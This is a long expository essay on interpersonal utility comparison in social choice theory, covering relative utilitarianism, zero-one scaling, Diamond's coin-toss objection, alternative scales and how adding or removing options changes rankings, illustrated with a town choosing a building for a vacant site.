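*Fairness and risk attitudes* describes Diamond's case as a choice between giving a good to one person and tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets it. If the coin lands heads, the first person gets the good, just as if we had given it to them outright. If it lands tails, the second person gets it, which is no better if the two have equal claims. The toss therefore never leads to a better result than giving the good to the first person. The paper points out that anyone who still prefers the toss violates State Dominance, roughly the principle that an option is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good however chance turns out.

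The best reply is that the toss matters even though neither result is better. A coin does nothing for Ann when she chooses for herself between two equally good options, since she bears the result either way. But when the town chooses between Ann and Bo, the coin gives Bo a chance he would not have if the town simply built the park, and a list of final results leaves that chance out.

A defender of the sum can try to make it favour the coin toss by describing the results more fully. Suppose Bo scores the park 0 if the town just imposes it but 0.1 if he has lost a fair toss, and Ann feels the same way about the library. The coin toss then has a total of 1.1, against 1 for imposing either building, and the axiom still holds. But *Fairness and risk attitudes* leaves open whether anyone can redescribe the results like this without contradiction. One difficulty is that expected utility requires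 people to rank every lottery over the listed results, including an impossible one that is certain to end in "the park, after a fair toss that Bo might have won".

According to Ma and Safra, Harsanyi also doubted that tossing coins promotes fairness, and thought it superfluous in any case, because "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given each child an equal chance of being each person. Ma and Safra show what follows from this view. Suppose an observer is equally likely to be Ann or Bo. If the town builds the park, she has a 50% chance of being Ann and getting Ann's best option, and a 50% chance of being Bo and getting his worst. She would have the same chances of a best or worst option if she were certain to be Ann and a coin decided what to build. If the source of the chance makes no difference, the two situations are equally good. The coin gives Bo the same even chance as Ann,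 so it is just as good for an observer who doesn't know which of them she will be, and therefore exactly as good as the park.

Their theorem extends this argument. It assumes that everybody's best result is equally good and everybody's worst equally bad, that the observer respects each person's preferences, and that she treats the chance of being born as a given person like any other chance. It also assumes a weak form of Diamond's idea: when people disagree about two lotteries, a mixture of them is at least as good as the worse one. An observer who is equally likely to be anyone must then maximize the average of scaled utilities, even though the independence axiom isn't one of the premises. Anyone who strictly prefers the coin must therefore value a real chance more than an imaginary chance of having been someone else. That doesn't seem hard to accept, since telling Bo that he might have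 been born as Ann gives him no chance of getting the library.

### Equal chances and equal results

Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish between judging options ex ante, before people know how chance will turn out, and ex post, once they know. Relative egalitarianism protects the person with the worst prospects ex ante. After the toss, one resident has 1 and the other has 0, just as if the town had never tossed the coin, so an egalitarian who cared only about final results would have no reason to prefer the toss.

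This can mean that the plan the rule ranks highest at the start no longer ranks highest once it is under way. Suppose the town could also build a playground, which both residents score 0.4. Before the toss, relative egalitarianism ranks the coin above the playground, because the coin gives each of them 0.5. After the toss, it ranks the playground above whichever option the coin selected, because the park gives Bo 0 and the library gives Ann 0. Adding the scaled utilities avoids this reversal, since the park and the library each total 1 and the playground only 0.8. A supporter of the coin can say that the town should honor the toss because the loser had a fair chance. But then the ranking after the toss has to depend on what happened before it, and scaled utilities alone don't include that information.

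Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, show that a condition of this kind separates the sum from the rule that maximizes the lowest utility. They take comparable utilities as given and find four axioms that both rules satisfy. The sum also satisfies a fifth, which requires that if we would choose an option both when it is sunny and when it rains, we also choose it before knowing the weather, using everyone's expected utilities. The lowest-utility rule satisfies a version that replaces each person's expected utility with the lower of their two possible utilities. That version suits people who can't assign probabilities to the weather, but Ann and Bo know the probabilities of a fair coin.

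### Sprumont's axioms

Sprumont still assumes that individuals satisfy expected utility, but he doesn't require it of society. He proves that relative egalitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the Pareto condition, anonymity and three further axioms:

- **Preference for compromise.** Suppose some people prefer a to b and all the others prefer b to a. If everyone finds c better than whichever of the two they like less, and no better than the other, society must rank c at least as high as a or at least as high as b.
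- **Independence of inessential expansions.** New options do not change the ranking of the existing ones if nobody finds them better than their best existing option or worse than their worst.
- **Separability.** Society's ranking of two options does not depend on the preferences of people who are indifferent between them.

Adding a bus shelter that both residents score 0.01 shows how these axioms lead to ranking options by their lowest score. The axioms rule out favoring Ann over Bo, or favoring parks over libraries for any reason except people's preferences, so society must find the park and the library equally good. The shelter is a compromise between them, so it must be at least as good as either. If both residents scored it 0.02, it would be better still by the Pareto condition, and so strictly better than the park. With two people, the same reasoning applies whenever one option has a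 higher lowest score than another, and separability follows from the other four axioms. With more people, separability is needed only to settle ties in the lowest score.

The shelter also shows how demanding the compromise axiom is, since replacing the park with it would lower Ann's utility by 0.99 and raise Bo's by 0.01. Sprumont acknowledges that a compromise may be very poor in this sense, and that his axiom goes beyond the concern for fair procedures in Diamond and Sen. Relative utilitarianism violates only this one of the five axioms. It satisfies the weaker requirement that a lottery between two options be at least as good as the worse of them, because the lottery's total always lies between theirs. Preferring Diamond's coin therefore doesn't commit someone to accepting the shelter without a further argument.

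Independence of inessential expansions fixes the scale. Without it, we could score an option by the proportion of all available lotteries that a person likes no better than that option. Ann's score for the market would still be 0.7 with the three buildings, but it would rise to 0.91 if the town added a fourth option that she liked as little as the library. The axiom rules this out because the new option lies within her existing range. Sprumont sees no compelling ethical reason for the axiom and defends it mainly as convenient. Peitler and Schlag use a very similar axiom about removing comparable options from the menu, along with the Pareto condition and anonymity. They arrive at the sum because they require society's preferences to satisfy expected utility.

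### Comparing gains and comparing levels

We can also see the disagreement as one about which comparisons between people the planner can make. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) starts from utilities instead of preferences and shows that standard axioms lead to adding up utilities if the planner can compare people's gains but not their levels. If the planner can compare levels but not gains, very similar axioms leave only two possibilities when two people disagree and one is worse off under both options. Because the planner can't take the size of anybody's gain into account, either the worse-off person always wins or the better-off person always does. Adding a minimal requirement of equity then leaves only leximin.

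Scores from 0 to 1 share a zero point and a unit, so they allow comparisons of both levels and gains across people. The scale therefore doesn't favor either adding the scores or protecting the worst-off person. It also allows rules in between, such as maximizing the product of the scores.

d'Aspremont and Gevers think leximin looks most extreme when the worst-off person opposes everyone else. In a town of 10,000, suppose one option gives a single resident 0.31 and all the others 0.32, while a second gives that resident 0.30 and all the others 1. Relative egalitarianism chooses the first option, although its total is about 3,200 and the second's is about 9,999. Diamond's case gives us no reason to go that far, since the two people in it have equal amounts to gain and lose.

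### Adding a vacant lot

Relative egalitarianism doesn't add scores, but it uses the same scale, so the available options can still affect its result. Suppose the town may also leave the lot vacant. Ann finds this much worse than the library, with a raw utility of −10, while Bo finds it as bad as the park, with a raw utility of 5. Ann's range doubles from 20 to 40, so her score for the market rises from 0.7 to 0.85 and her score for the library from 0 to 0.5. Bo's scores for the buildings stay the same.

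The library now has a total of 1.5 against 1.35 for the market, so relative utilitarianism switches to the library. Relative egalitarianism also switches, but only through its tie-break, because the lowest score is 0.5 for both buildings and the other resident's score is 1 for the library and 0.85 for the market. If the town can use lotteries, the egalitarian choice changes without a tie, and the library's chance rises from about 17% to about 41%. Independence of inessential expansions doesn't prevent these changes, because Ann finds the vacant lot worse than anything on the original list. The choice therefore depends on the available options because of the scaling, and replacing the sum with the lowest score doesn't remove that dependence.

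## The objection that equal ranges hide unequal stakes

Relative utilitarianism and relative egalitarianism both set the distance from a person's worst option to their best at 1. Yet getting the worst option instead of the best may be a mild disappointment for one person and may mean death for another. The problem is easiest to see with only two options.

### Two options and majority rule

When there are only two options, relative utilitarianism is the same as a majority vote, because each option's total is the number of people who prefer it. Choices between lotteries can't show who cares more in this case, since there is no third option to compare with the other two.

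Suppose the town can build only a park or a library. Ann lives beside the site and has wanted a park for years, while Bo and his neighbour live across town and would find a library slightly more convenient. After scaling, the library wins 2 to 1.

If we had an independent measure of welfare, we could multiply each person's score by the amount of welfare between their worst and best options and add the results. Ann would get the park whenever she had more at stake than the other two put together. Relative utilitarianism can't make that correction, because it treats the three amounts as equal.

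### Pearce's kindergarten

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, imagines choosing between two options, x and y, for five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x and the fifth prefers y. Knowing only this, he would choose x. A messenger then tells him that the first four children would each get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, and that the fifth has a fatal illness. Under y she gets treatment and recovers, while under x she dies a long and terrifying death. Pearce now wants y, although nobody's ranking has changed.

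He uses the example against Arrow, who assumed in 1950 that a preference ordering completely describes a person's tastes. But it also counts against zero–one scaling over the two options, under which x wins by 4 to 1.

One might reply that the messenger has described the options but told us nothing new about the preferences. Pearce agrees and changes the story. This time the first four children say they guess x would be better and ask to go back to playing. The fifth says x would plunge her into a crisis that she would probably never get out of. No ranking has changed, and Pearce again leans towards y.

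In a 1987 passage that Pearce quotes, Amartya Sen raises a related worry about rules that treat the gap between two options as larger when a person ranks more options between them. He finds the argument for this "not entirely convincing", because many options may fit into a small gap while a large gap may happen to be empty. In the kindergarten, the gap between life and death and the gap between 1,000 toys and 1,001 are both empty.

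Zero–one scaling answers Sen's objection about gaps within a person's range, because lotteries measure those gaps regardless of how many options fall within them. The objection still applies to the range as a whole, which has the same length for everyone. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) list Sen's 1970 book among the works that criticise the scale, along with books by Arrow and by Luce and Raiffa.

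### Adding the possible deaths of the other children

Peitler and Schlag respond to the example by adding four options. In each, one of the first four children dies and every other child gets 1,001 toys. We can use these hypothetical options to find out how much a toy matters to a child compared with staying alive.

Suppose the fifth child also gets 1,000 toys if she recovers, and each child would accept a risk of death of at most e to have one more toy. A child is then indifferent between 1,000 toys for certain and a lottery that gives 1,001 toys with probability 1 − e and death with probability e, so 1,000 toys score 1 − e on the new scale.

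| | x | y | One of the first four dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first four children | 1 | 1 − e | 0 for the child who dies, 1 for the rest |
| Fifth child | 0 | 1 − e | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 5 − 5e | 4 |

Option y wins if 5 − 5e is greater than 4, which means e is below 1/5. Option x could win only if the children were willing to run a 20% risk of death for one more toy. If e is one in a million, y wins by 4.999995 to 4.

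The reply works only if the planner adds all four options. If the planner leaves out the one in which the fourth child dies, that child's worst option is having 1,000 toys, which scores 0. The total for y falls to 4 − 4e, and x wins again with 4, so the fifth child dies because the planner omitted an option that nobody intends to choose. One of Peitler and Schlag's two rules prevents this by scaling over every possible option, while the other scales over the menu and would still select x.

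### Unequal stakes on the widest scale

Adding options solves the kindergarten case because we assume that staying alive is worth about the same to each child. Pearce notes that this could be false. The fifth child might be so depressed that she barely prefers life to death. Her range would still be 1, the same as for a child who loves being alive.

Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, gives a case in which nobody's life is at risk. He and John are each in the circumstances they would choose above all others, but John is depressed there and Sevilla is quite happy. Both score 1, so the zero–one scale treats them as equally well off. A defender of the scale who denies that anyone could be depressed in the circumstances they like best is making a claim about how people's choices relate to their feelings, and economists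 turned to choices so that they wouldn't have to know what other people feel.

Widening the set of options doesn't help with such cases, because the scale still makes every person's range equal to 1. Someone whose best and worst lives differ little in welfare counts as much as someone whose best and worst lives differ enormously.

How much this matters depends on the choice. In Harsanyi's weighted sum, the market comes first whenever Ann's share of the weight is between 5/12 and 5/8. Relative utilitarianism therefore picks the option with the most welfare even if Ann has up to two thirds more at stake than Bo, or up to two sevenths less. If the park and the library are the only options, there is no such margin, because their scores tie and any difference in stakes should break the tie.

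### Hausman's argument about preference satisfaction

According to the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer it, whatever they feel about it. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that anyone who holds this theory has to compare people by the zero–one rule. He thought the rule's comparisons were implausible and saw this as a reason to give up the theory.

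Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a critical note of 1996 that borrows the title of Hausman's article, sets out his argument in three steps:

- If welfare is preference satisfaction, the zero–one rule is the only way to compare it between people.
- The zero–one rule is unfair.
- A theory of welfare is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people.

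A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, summarizes Hausman's reasoning for the first step. (An AI model wrote the summary, and the person who posted it reports that Hausman thinks it accurate.) Suppose Ira and Jill are each at the bottom of their own rankings. Neither has any preference satisfaction, so on the theory they are equally badly off. Anyone who still thinks Jill is worse off must be using some other idea of welfare, such as how much she suffers. Similar reasoning applies to people at the top of their rankings.

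Hausman has a second argument for the same conclusion. Suppose Jill's preferences became identical to Ira's, while her welfare, considered on its own, stayed the same. Someone who had placed the bottom of her range below the bottom of his would have to say both that her welfare had changed and that it hadn't.

A ranking isn't enough for positions between the top and the bottom. Counting the options above and below Jill's position doesn't solve this, because the count depends on how finely we divide the options, and with lotteries there are infinitely many. We need utilities that measure distance, and they must have an upper and a lower limit, since otherwise every position would be infinitely far from both ends. Hausman doubts that many people's preferences come close to meeting these requirements.

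None of this assumes that the scale is fair, whereas earlier defenders, such as Isbell in 1959, had argued for the scale on the grounds that it was. Hammond, Sen, Rawls and Griffin had criticised the scale, but Hausman directs their objections at the theory that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. If two people at the same point on their scales are clearly not equally well off, he argues, then being well off must be something other than having one's preferences satisfied.

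Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, feasible or not. He concedes that people who are good at imagining bliss will be worse off. Suppose Bo dreams of a concert hall that would double his range, and Ann has no such dreams. The library now scores 0.5 for Bo and the market 0.25, so the market's total falls to 0.95 and the park wins with 1. Bo is worse off than if he had never imagined the hall. Hausman blames the theory, or the use of people's actual preferences, rather than his account of how to compare them.

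Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments for the first step fail, and that the third step, if correct, could undermine other plausible theories of welfare too. The second reply has some force, because people who equate welfare with pleasure, for instance, have no agreed way of comparing one person's pleasures with another's.

If Hausman is right, a defender of relative utilitarianism can answer the objection about stakes by accepting the preference theory. There is then no further fact about how much Ann or Bo has at stake, so scaling leaves nothing out. But the defender must also accept that John is as well off as Sevilla, and scale over everything people can conceive of instead of the options on the menu. The theory is even harder to accept for other species. In the discussion below the Forum summary, one participant objects that moving a bacterium from its worst state to its best would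 be as good as doing the same for a human. Another replies that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally, but concedes that animals and humans would probably get the same weight.

### Equal capacity as an ethical postulate

Karni and Weymark defend equal ranges by treating everyone as if they had the same capacity for well-being, without claiming that they do. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the postulate of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethical principle and not on scientific demonstration. On Karni and Weymark's approach, differences in people's capacities have "no normative significance".

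Giving everyone the same range is attractive in the case of the depressed child. Suppose she and a cheerful child are both dying, and there is only enough medicine for one. A planner who maximised welfare would save the cheerful child, but one who set both ranges at 1 would find the two claims equal, and most of us would want to say the same.

But the planner must then ignore differences in capacity in every case. Suppose two patients have the same injury, but one feels pain far more intensely, and there is only one dose of painkiller. Each patient scores 1 with the dose and 0 without it, so the planner is indifferent. Yet the difference between the patients seems morally significant.

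Robbins's postulate also gives relative utilitarianism less support than it appears to. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* describes it as the assumption that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction in similar circumstances. When x and y are the only options, the children are not in similar circumstances, since four stand to lose a toy and the fifth her life. Someone who thinks all five have the same capacity for satisfaction should choose y.

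The postulate therefore justifies equal ranges only if people's extremes are alike in ordinary, describable ways. Segal's model comes close to meeting this condition, because everyone's scale runs from receiving nothing to receiving all of society's resources. The vacant site case may not meet it. If Ann lives next to the site and Bo lives across town, she has more at stake than he does even if their capacities are the same.

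### Fair treatment and equal votes

Some defenders don't rely on capacities. According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, Isbell and Segal deny that the scale assumes anything about what the best and worst options mean to different people. They hold that fairness requires society to treat everyone's best option as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad.

An example from Luce and Raiffa (1957) makes it hard to accept in general that fairness requires giving everyone's preferences the same range. They considered small gambles over $1 for a rich person and a poor one. If a planner must decide which of the two gets a dollar, scaling assigns each person 1 for getting it and 0 for not getting it, so the two options have the same total. But fairness doesn't seem to require indifference about who gets the dollar.

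We can also read the scores as votes. Nobody can raise one option above another by more than 1, so no one gains influence by claiming to care more than others. With two options, this is one person, one vote. Many people accept majority rule without believing that all voters have equal stakes, and they could accept relative utilitarianism on the same grounds.

On this defence, the total no longer measures how good an option is for the people concerned. It identifies the option that wins under a fair procedure, and a fair procedure can have a terrible result, as it would in the kindergarten. A defender therefore needs other rules to keep certain matters, such as a child's life, from being put to the vote.

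The slogan "one person one vote" isn't specific to the zero-to-one scale either. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, use it for a scale on which Ann could count ten times as much as Bo. They contrast it with the "one dollar one vote" of a competitive market, which in one of their examples maximises a sum of utilities weighted by wealth.

### Counting noticeable differences

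Their scale uses Edgeworth's unit, the just-noticeable difference. When Ann could distinguish twice as many steps as Bo, the park beat the market only narrowly. If she can distinguish 100 steps and he can distinguish only 10, the park wins easily. In units of Bo's range, the totals are then 10 for the park, 7.5 for the market and 1 for the library.

The standard theory of choice has no room for such steps because it assumes that indifference is transitive. Argenziano and Gilboa repeat an example of Luce's about coffee. Nobody can tell a cup without sugar from a cup with one grain in it, or a cup with one grain from a cup with two, and so on. If indifference were transitive, coffee drinkers would be indifferent to any amount of sugar. The paper therefore assumes that a person prefers a to b only when

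u(a) − u(b) > δ

where δ is that person's just-noticeable difference. If we multiply u by ten, δ also becomes ten times larger, so u/δ doesn't depend on the unit we started with.

The case for weighting all steps equally rests on a condition called consistency. It says that if only one person's goods change, society prefers the new situation exactly when that person does. Society has a threshold of its own, which we can set at 1. If Ann's utility rises by exactly δ, she doesn't notice, so society's utility can rise by at most 1. She does notice any larger rise, so any larger rise must increase society's utility by more than 1. Since society's utility varies continuously, a rise of exactly δ for Ann must add exactly 1. The same is true of Bo with his own δ. For changes made up of whole steps, society must therefore maximise

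u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the vacant site. It concerns goods that each person has separately, whereas any building affects both Ann and Bo. It also assumes that people's utilities have no upper or lower limit, so nobody has a best or worst option and zero–one scaling is impossible.

A scale that counts noticeable differences fits many ordinary judgements about stakes. In one of Argenziano and Gilboa's examples, two colleagues want the only parking space beside their office. Jim uses a wheelchair and Bob can walk. If parking elsewhere means climbing two steps, Jim will notice the difference and Bob won't, so Jim should have the space. Zero–one scaling over these two options would give Jim and Bob equal claims. Counting noticeable differences also solves the kindergarten case without extra options, because a child with 1,000 toys would hardly notice another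 one.

Counting the differences people notice works less well with wine. Suppose we have one excellent bottle and one ordinary bottle to give to two people, only one of whom is a connoisseur. The connoisseur notices many differences between the wines, so they get the excellent bottle under this scale. Argenziano and Gilboa admit that many readers will find this unfair, since the connoisseur has probably been lucky enough to drink good wine before. They suggest counting the differences that the other person could learn to notice, but leave the details for future research.

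A person can also notice a difference without caring about it. A piano tuner, for example, may hear dozens of steps between two notes without preferring either. Argenziano and Gilboa say that noticeable differences make it possible to compare people's utilities, but that this alone doesn't show that we should compare them in this way.

### Equal marginal utility at the poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber set the unit by the value of a little extra money. In their model each person receives an amount c of a single good, consumption, and z is the poverty line. A person's marginal utility at the line, u′(z), is the rate at which their utility rises with consumption there. The score is

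(u(c) − u(z)) / u′(z)

Everyone scores 0 at the poverty line, and a small gain from there counts the same for everybody. We would get the same scale by setting each person's range to 1 between a consumption level just below the line and one just above it, then converting the scores into units of consumption. Unlike relative utilitarianism, this method sets everyone's unit in similar circumstances, as Robbins's postulate requires.

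One of the paper's two derivations adds a principle about transfers to Harsanyi's premises. If money moves from someone above the line to someone below it, and neither crosses the line, society must not be worse off. Suppose Ann is just below the line and Bo is just above it. A small transfer from Bo to Ann adds her weight times her marginal utility to the social total and subtracts his weight times his, so the first product must be at least as large as the second. If Bo is below the line and Ann above it, the reverse must hold. At the line, the two products must therefore be equal, so each person's weight is proportional to 1/u′(z). The derivation assumes that nobody likes risk, so marginal utility never rises with consumption.

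The other derivation drops that assumption and compares societies with different members. One premise is that if everybody is at a certain critical level of consumption, adding another person at that level makes society neither better nor worse. Another is that when everyone faces the same risk, replacing a member with a less risk-averse one does not make society worse off. These premises and a Pareto condition lead to the same scale, with the critical level as z.

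Dividing 100 units of consumption between two people shows how the poverty-line scale differs from zero–one scaling. One person is cautious and has utility √c, where c is their own consumption, and the other is neutral about risk and has utility c. The poverty line is 36 units. If both people's ranges run from 0 to 100 units, their zero–one scores are √c/10 and c/100. Their poverty-line scores are 12(√c − 6) and c − 36.

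| Cautious person's share | Other person's share | Zero–one total | Poverty-line total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 1.25 | 27 |
| 36 | 64 | 1.24 | 28 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.21 | 26.9 |

Relative utilitarianism selects the first division, which leaves the cautious person in poverty although there is enough to keep both people out of it. The poverty-line scale leads to the second. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that their rule never leaves anyone below the line when there is enough for everybody to reach it, but with zero–one scaling, some combinations of preferences would lead a planner to give one person almost everything.

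The two scales also differ on who is worse off. If both people have 25 units, the cautious person scores 0.5 on the zero–one scale and the person who doesn't mind risk scores 0.25, so relative egalitarianism would give priority to the second person. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this counterintuitive because they consider risk aversion a burden. On their scale the cautious person has the lower score, −12 against −11.

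Luce and Raiffa's two people also differ on this scale. Suppose both get utility √c from living on c dollars a day, and the poverty line is $36 a day. If the rich person lives on $2,500 a day and the poor person on $25, an extra dollar is worth about 0.12 to the rich person and about 1.2 to the poor one.

But it is also a stipulation that marginal utilities are equal at the poverty line. Someone who needs expensive care may get much less out of $36 a day than other people. Fleurbaey and Zuber allow for this by letting consumption stand for a broader measure of well-being that we can compare between people. That helps only if we can already make such comparisons, and a scale was supposed to make them possible. They don't claim that their proposal is unquestionably the best.

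To use the scale for the vacant site, the town would have to express each building's value to Ann and Bo as an amount of consumption. Suppose both live at the poverty line, Ann would pay up to $200 to have the park instead of the library, and Bo would pay up to $20 to have the library instead of the park. If these sums are small compared with their incomes, the market is worth about $140 more than the library to Ann and about $10 more than the park to Bo. The totals are roughly 200 for the park, 150 for the market and 20 for the library, the same proportions as when we counted noticeable steps. If Bo were much poorer than Ann and would still pay $20, each of his dollars would count for more than one of hers, and if the difference in income were large enough, the market would again have the highest total.

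## How adding or removing an option changes the ranking

Under relative utilitarianism, Ann's unit is the distance between her best and worst options in the reference set, so it depends on which uses the town considers for the vacant site. A new option that she likes more than the park, or less than the library, lengthens that distance, and every difference between the old options then counts for less on her scale. If we measured her stakes in noticeable steps or in dollars at the poverty line, her unit would stay the same whatever options were on the list.

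### The old range divided by the new

Suppose a person's range is R and a new option lengthens it to R′. The difference between their scores for two old options x and y was (u(x) − u(y))/R and is now (u(x) − u(y))/R′, so

new difference = old difference × R/R′

The person's zero point may also move, but this changes every old option's total by the same amount, so it can't change their order. For the ranking of the old options, adding the new one is therefore equivalent to multiplying the person's weight by R/R′. A range never gets shorter when the reference set grows, so the weight either falls or, if the new option lies within the person's old range, stays the same.

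If that is true of everybody, the new option is what Peitler and Schlag call comparable. (Dhillon and Mertens's redundant options are a narrower class.) A comparable option can win, but it can't change how the others rank against each other. The community garden from the bargaining example is comparable, since it scores 0.9 for Ann and 0.4 for Bo. When it is added, it wins with a total of 1.3, while the park, the market and the library keep their totals of 1, 1.2 and 1.

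An option outside somebody's range may also leave the order of the old options unchanged. If it doubles both Ann's range and Bo's, it halves both weights and the order stays the same. The order changes only if one person's range grows sufficiently more than another's. With Bo's range fixed, the market stays ahead of the library until Ann's range has grown by 40%, from 20 to 28. To stretch her range further, a new option would have to be below 2 or above 38 on her raw scale. With Ann's range fixed, the market stays ahead of the park until Bo's range has grown by two thirds.

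### A vacant lot and a stadium

The vacant lot from the discussion of relative egalitarianism, which Ann puts at −10 and Bo at 5, is well past the threshold. So is a stadium that Ann puts at 50 and Bo at 5. Adding either one doubles Ann's range to 40 and leaves Bo's at 2. The table gives the total scores.

| | Park | Market | Library | New option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | – |
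| With the vacant lot | 1 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 0 |
| With the stadium | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

Adding either the lot or the stadium halves Ann's weight on the three buildings, so in both cases the library beats the market by 0.15 and the market beats the park by 0.35. All three totals are 0.5 higher with the lot than with the stadium, because only the lot lowers Ann's zero point.

The lot is the more troubling addition. Neither resident prefers it to anything on the original list, yet adding it makes Ann's least favorite building win. Her strong dislike of leaving the site empty widens her range, which shrinks the scaled differences between her other options and gives her less say over what to build. If she had scored the lot 5 instead of −10, her range would have grown only to 25, and the market would still have won. If she had scored it −970, her range would have been 1,000, and the difference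 between the park and the library would have counted for 0.02 on her scale, against 1 on Bo's.

The stadium's effect is partly reasonable. A coin toss between the stadium and the library has an expected utility of 30 for Ann and 6 for Bo, while the market gives them 24 and 6. The Pareto condition therefore requires society to prefer the coin toss to the market. Under expected utility, this means the stadium or the library must rank above the market, so the market couldn't stay in first place whatever weights the planner used. But the Pareto condition doesn't require the library to overtake the market. On the original scales it wouldn't, and the stadium would win outright with 2 points from Ann. Rescaling cuts those 2 points to 1, so the stadium only ties with the library.

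Removing an option can raise people's weights. Suppose the town drops the library from the original list. Ann's range shrinks from 20 to 6 and Bo's from 2 to 1, so her weight grows by a factor of 10/3 and his by a factor of 2. The market used to lead the park by 0.2, but now they tie, as always happens when only two options remain and two people rank them in opposite orders.

People therefore have a reason to care about which options are listed. If the town scales over whatever anyone proposes, Bo can get the library by proposing the vacant lot, which nobody wants. Ann can respond by proposing a nightclub, which nobody wants either. She finds it as bad as the library, and Bo puts it at 1 on his raw scale, which triples his range. If the nightclub were the only addition, the park would win. With both additions, the market narrowly wins again, with 1.68 against 1.67 for the park. Ann and Bo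 can change the result in these ways without lying about their preferences.

### The same two options on two days

Suppose that on Monday the council's options include leaving the lot vacant, and it ranks the library above the market. On Tuesday it learns that the law forbids leaving the site empty, so it removes that option and ranks the market above the library, even though Ann's and Bo's preferences have not changed.

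We would find this odd in a single person. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes someone who chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse. The diner violates a standard requirement of consistent choice, which economists call condition α: an option chosen from a longer list must still be chosen from any shorter list that contains it. The town violates it too, since it chooses the library from four options but the market when one of the other two is removed.

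The ranking on each day is transitive and satisfies expected utility. The conflict appears only when we compare rankings from different menus. Relative utilitarianism violates a requirement that Peitler and Schlag found implicit in Arrow's framework, which they call menu independence.

Arrow's independence condition concerns changes in people's preferences, not changes in the menu. When Ann's score for the market fell to 0.4, the park overtook the market even though nobody had changed how they ranked the two. With all three buildings on the menu, that reversal doesn't strictly violate the condition as Peitler and Schlag state it, because the preferences that changed were about options on the menu. It becomes a violation if we also assume menu independence and apply the ranking to a menu of just the park and the market.

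A planner could avoid the conflict between Monday's and Tuesday's rankings by scaling each person's preferences over a fixed set of options wider than either day's menu. The lot would then affect the ranking on both days, even on the day when it can't be chosen. Arrow's impossibility result implies that avoiding both problems requires giving up one of his other conditions.

### Comparison with the Borda count

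Karni and Weymark raise this problem against their own rule in their concluding remarks. They add an option that one person likes best and that leaves everyone else's best and worst options unchanged, much as the stadium does. That person's strengths of preference are then "recalibrated", which may reverse society's ranking of two old options. They call this "arguably an unsatisfactory feature of relative utilitarianism" and compare it with the Borda count, the points system in Arrow's club election.

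The comparison is fair, but different additions change the ranking under the two rules. Under the Borda count, a voter gives 0 points to the option they rank last, 1 to the next, and so on. The park, the market and the library then tie at 2 points each. If the bus shelter that both residents score at 0.01 is added, each of them ranks it between the market and their last choice. This breaks the tie in the market's favor, with 4 points for the market, 3 each for the park and the library, and 2 for the shelter. Under relative utilitarianism, the shelter gets a total of 0.02 and the other totals don't change, because the shelter lies within both residents' existing ranges.

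The Borda count is less sensitive to extreme options than relative utilitarianism. Adding one option can change the gap between two others on a voter's list by at most one point, whether Ann finds the vacant lot slightly worse than the library or a thousand times worse. Under relative utilitarianism, one sufficiently extreme option can bring her weight in the choice among the others arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who wants to change the result may therefore need only one added option under relative utilitarianism, but many under the Borda count, all placed between the right pair of options.

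### Scaling over undominated results

Gonczarowski and Segev propose a fix for cases like the vacant lot. Each person's scale runs from 0 for their worst result on the Pareto frontier to 1 for their best, so dominated options and lotteries don't affect it. V(x) is the average of everyone's scores for x on these scales. They measure the inefficiency of x by subtracting V(x) from the highest V of any option, and call the difference the Frontier-normalized Loss in Average Welfare, or FLAW.

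On the original list, no building dominates another and no lottery dominates any of them, so all three buildings are on the frontier and the scales are the ordinary ones. When the lot is added, every building dominates it. For example, the park is better for Ann and just as good for Bo. The lot is off the frontier, so Ann's range stays at 20. Her score for the lot is −1, because options off the frontier can score below zero.

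The stadium is on the frontier because nothing else is as good for Ann. It dominates the park, and the coin toss between the stadium and the library dominates the market. The frontier now runs from the stadium to the library, and Ann's range is 40, as under relative utilitarianism.

| FLAW | Park | Market | Library | New option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | – |
| With the vacant lot | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
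| With the stadium | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |

The repair stops the lot from affecting how the other options rank and leaves the stadium's effect unchanged. It would also stop the nightclub from affecting the ranking, since the library dominates it. The residents can no longer gain by proposing options that are bad for everybody.

The numbers can also be used to compare lotteries. The park's FLAW is one eleventh of the lot's, so society is indifferent between the park and a lottery with a 1/11 chance of the lot and a 10/11 chance of the market. Gonczarowski and Segev want a measure that can also compare losses between different problems. They apply FLAW to a common way of allocating objects without money, in which people take turns in random order, picking their favorite of those left. The average loss under this method never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 of a person's range. No method that uses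 only people's rankings and gives them no reason to lie can reduce the worst-case loss by more than 28%.

Gonczarowski and Segev derive the measure from six axioms, and the one about irrelevant options distinguishes it from relative utilitarianism. It applies when some options are removed but everyone's best option and worst undominated result are still as good for them as before. The differences in inefficiency between the remaining options must then stay the same. In a footnote, they report that replacing "worst undominated result" with "worst option" and keeping the other five axioms leads to relative utilitarianism by a similar proof, for any number of people and options. The two rules therefore differ on whether a dominated option may set the bottom of someone's scale.

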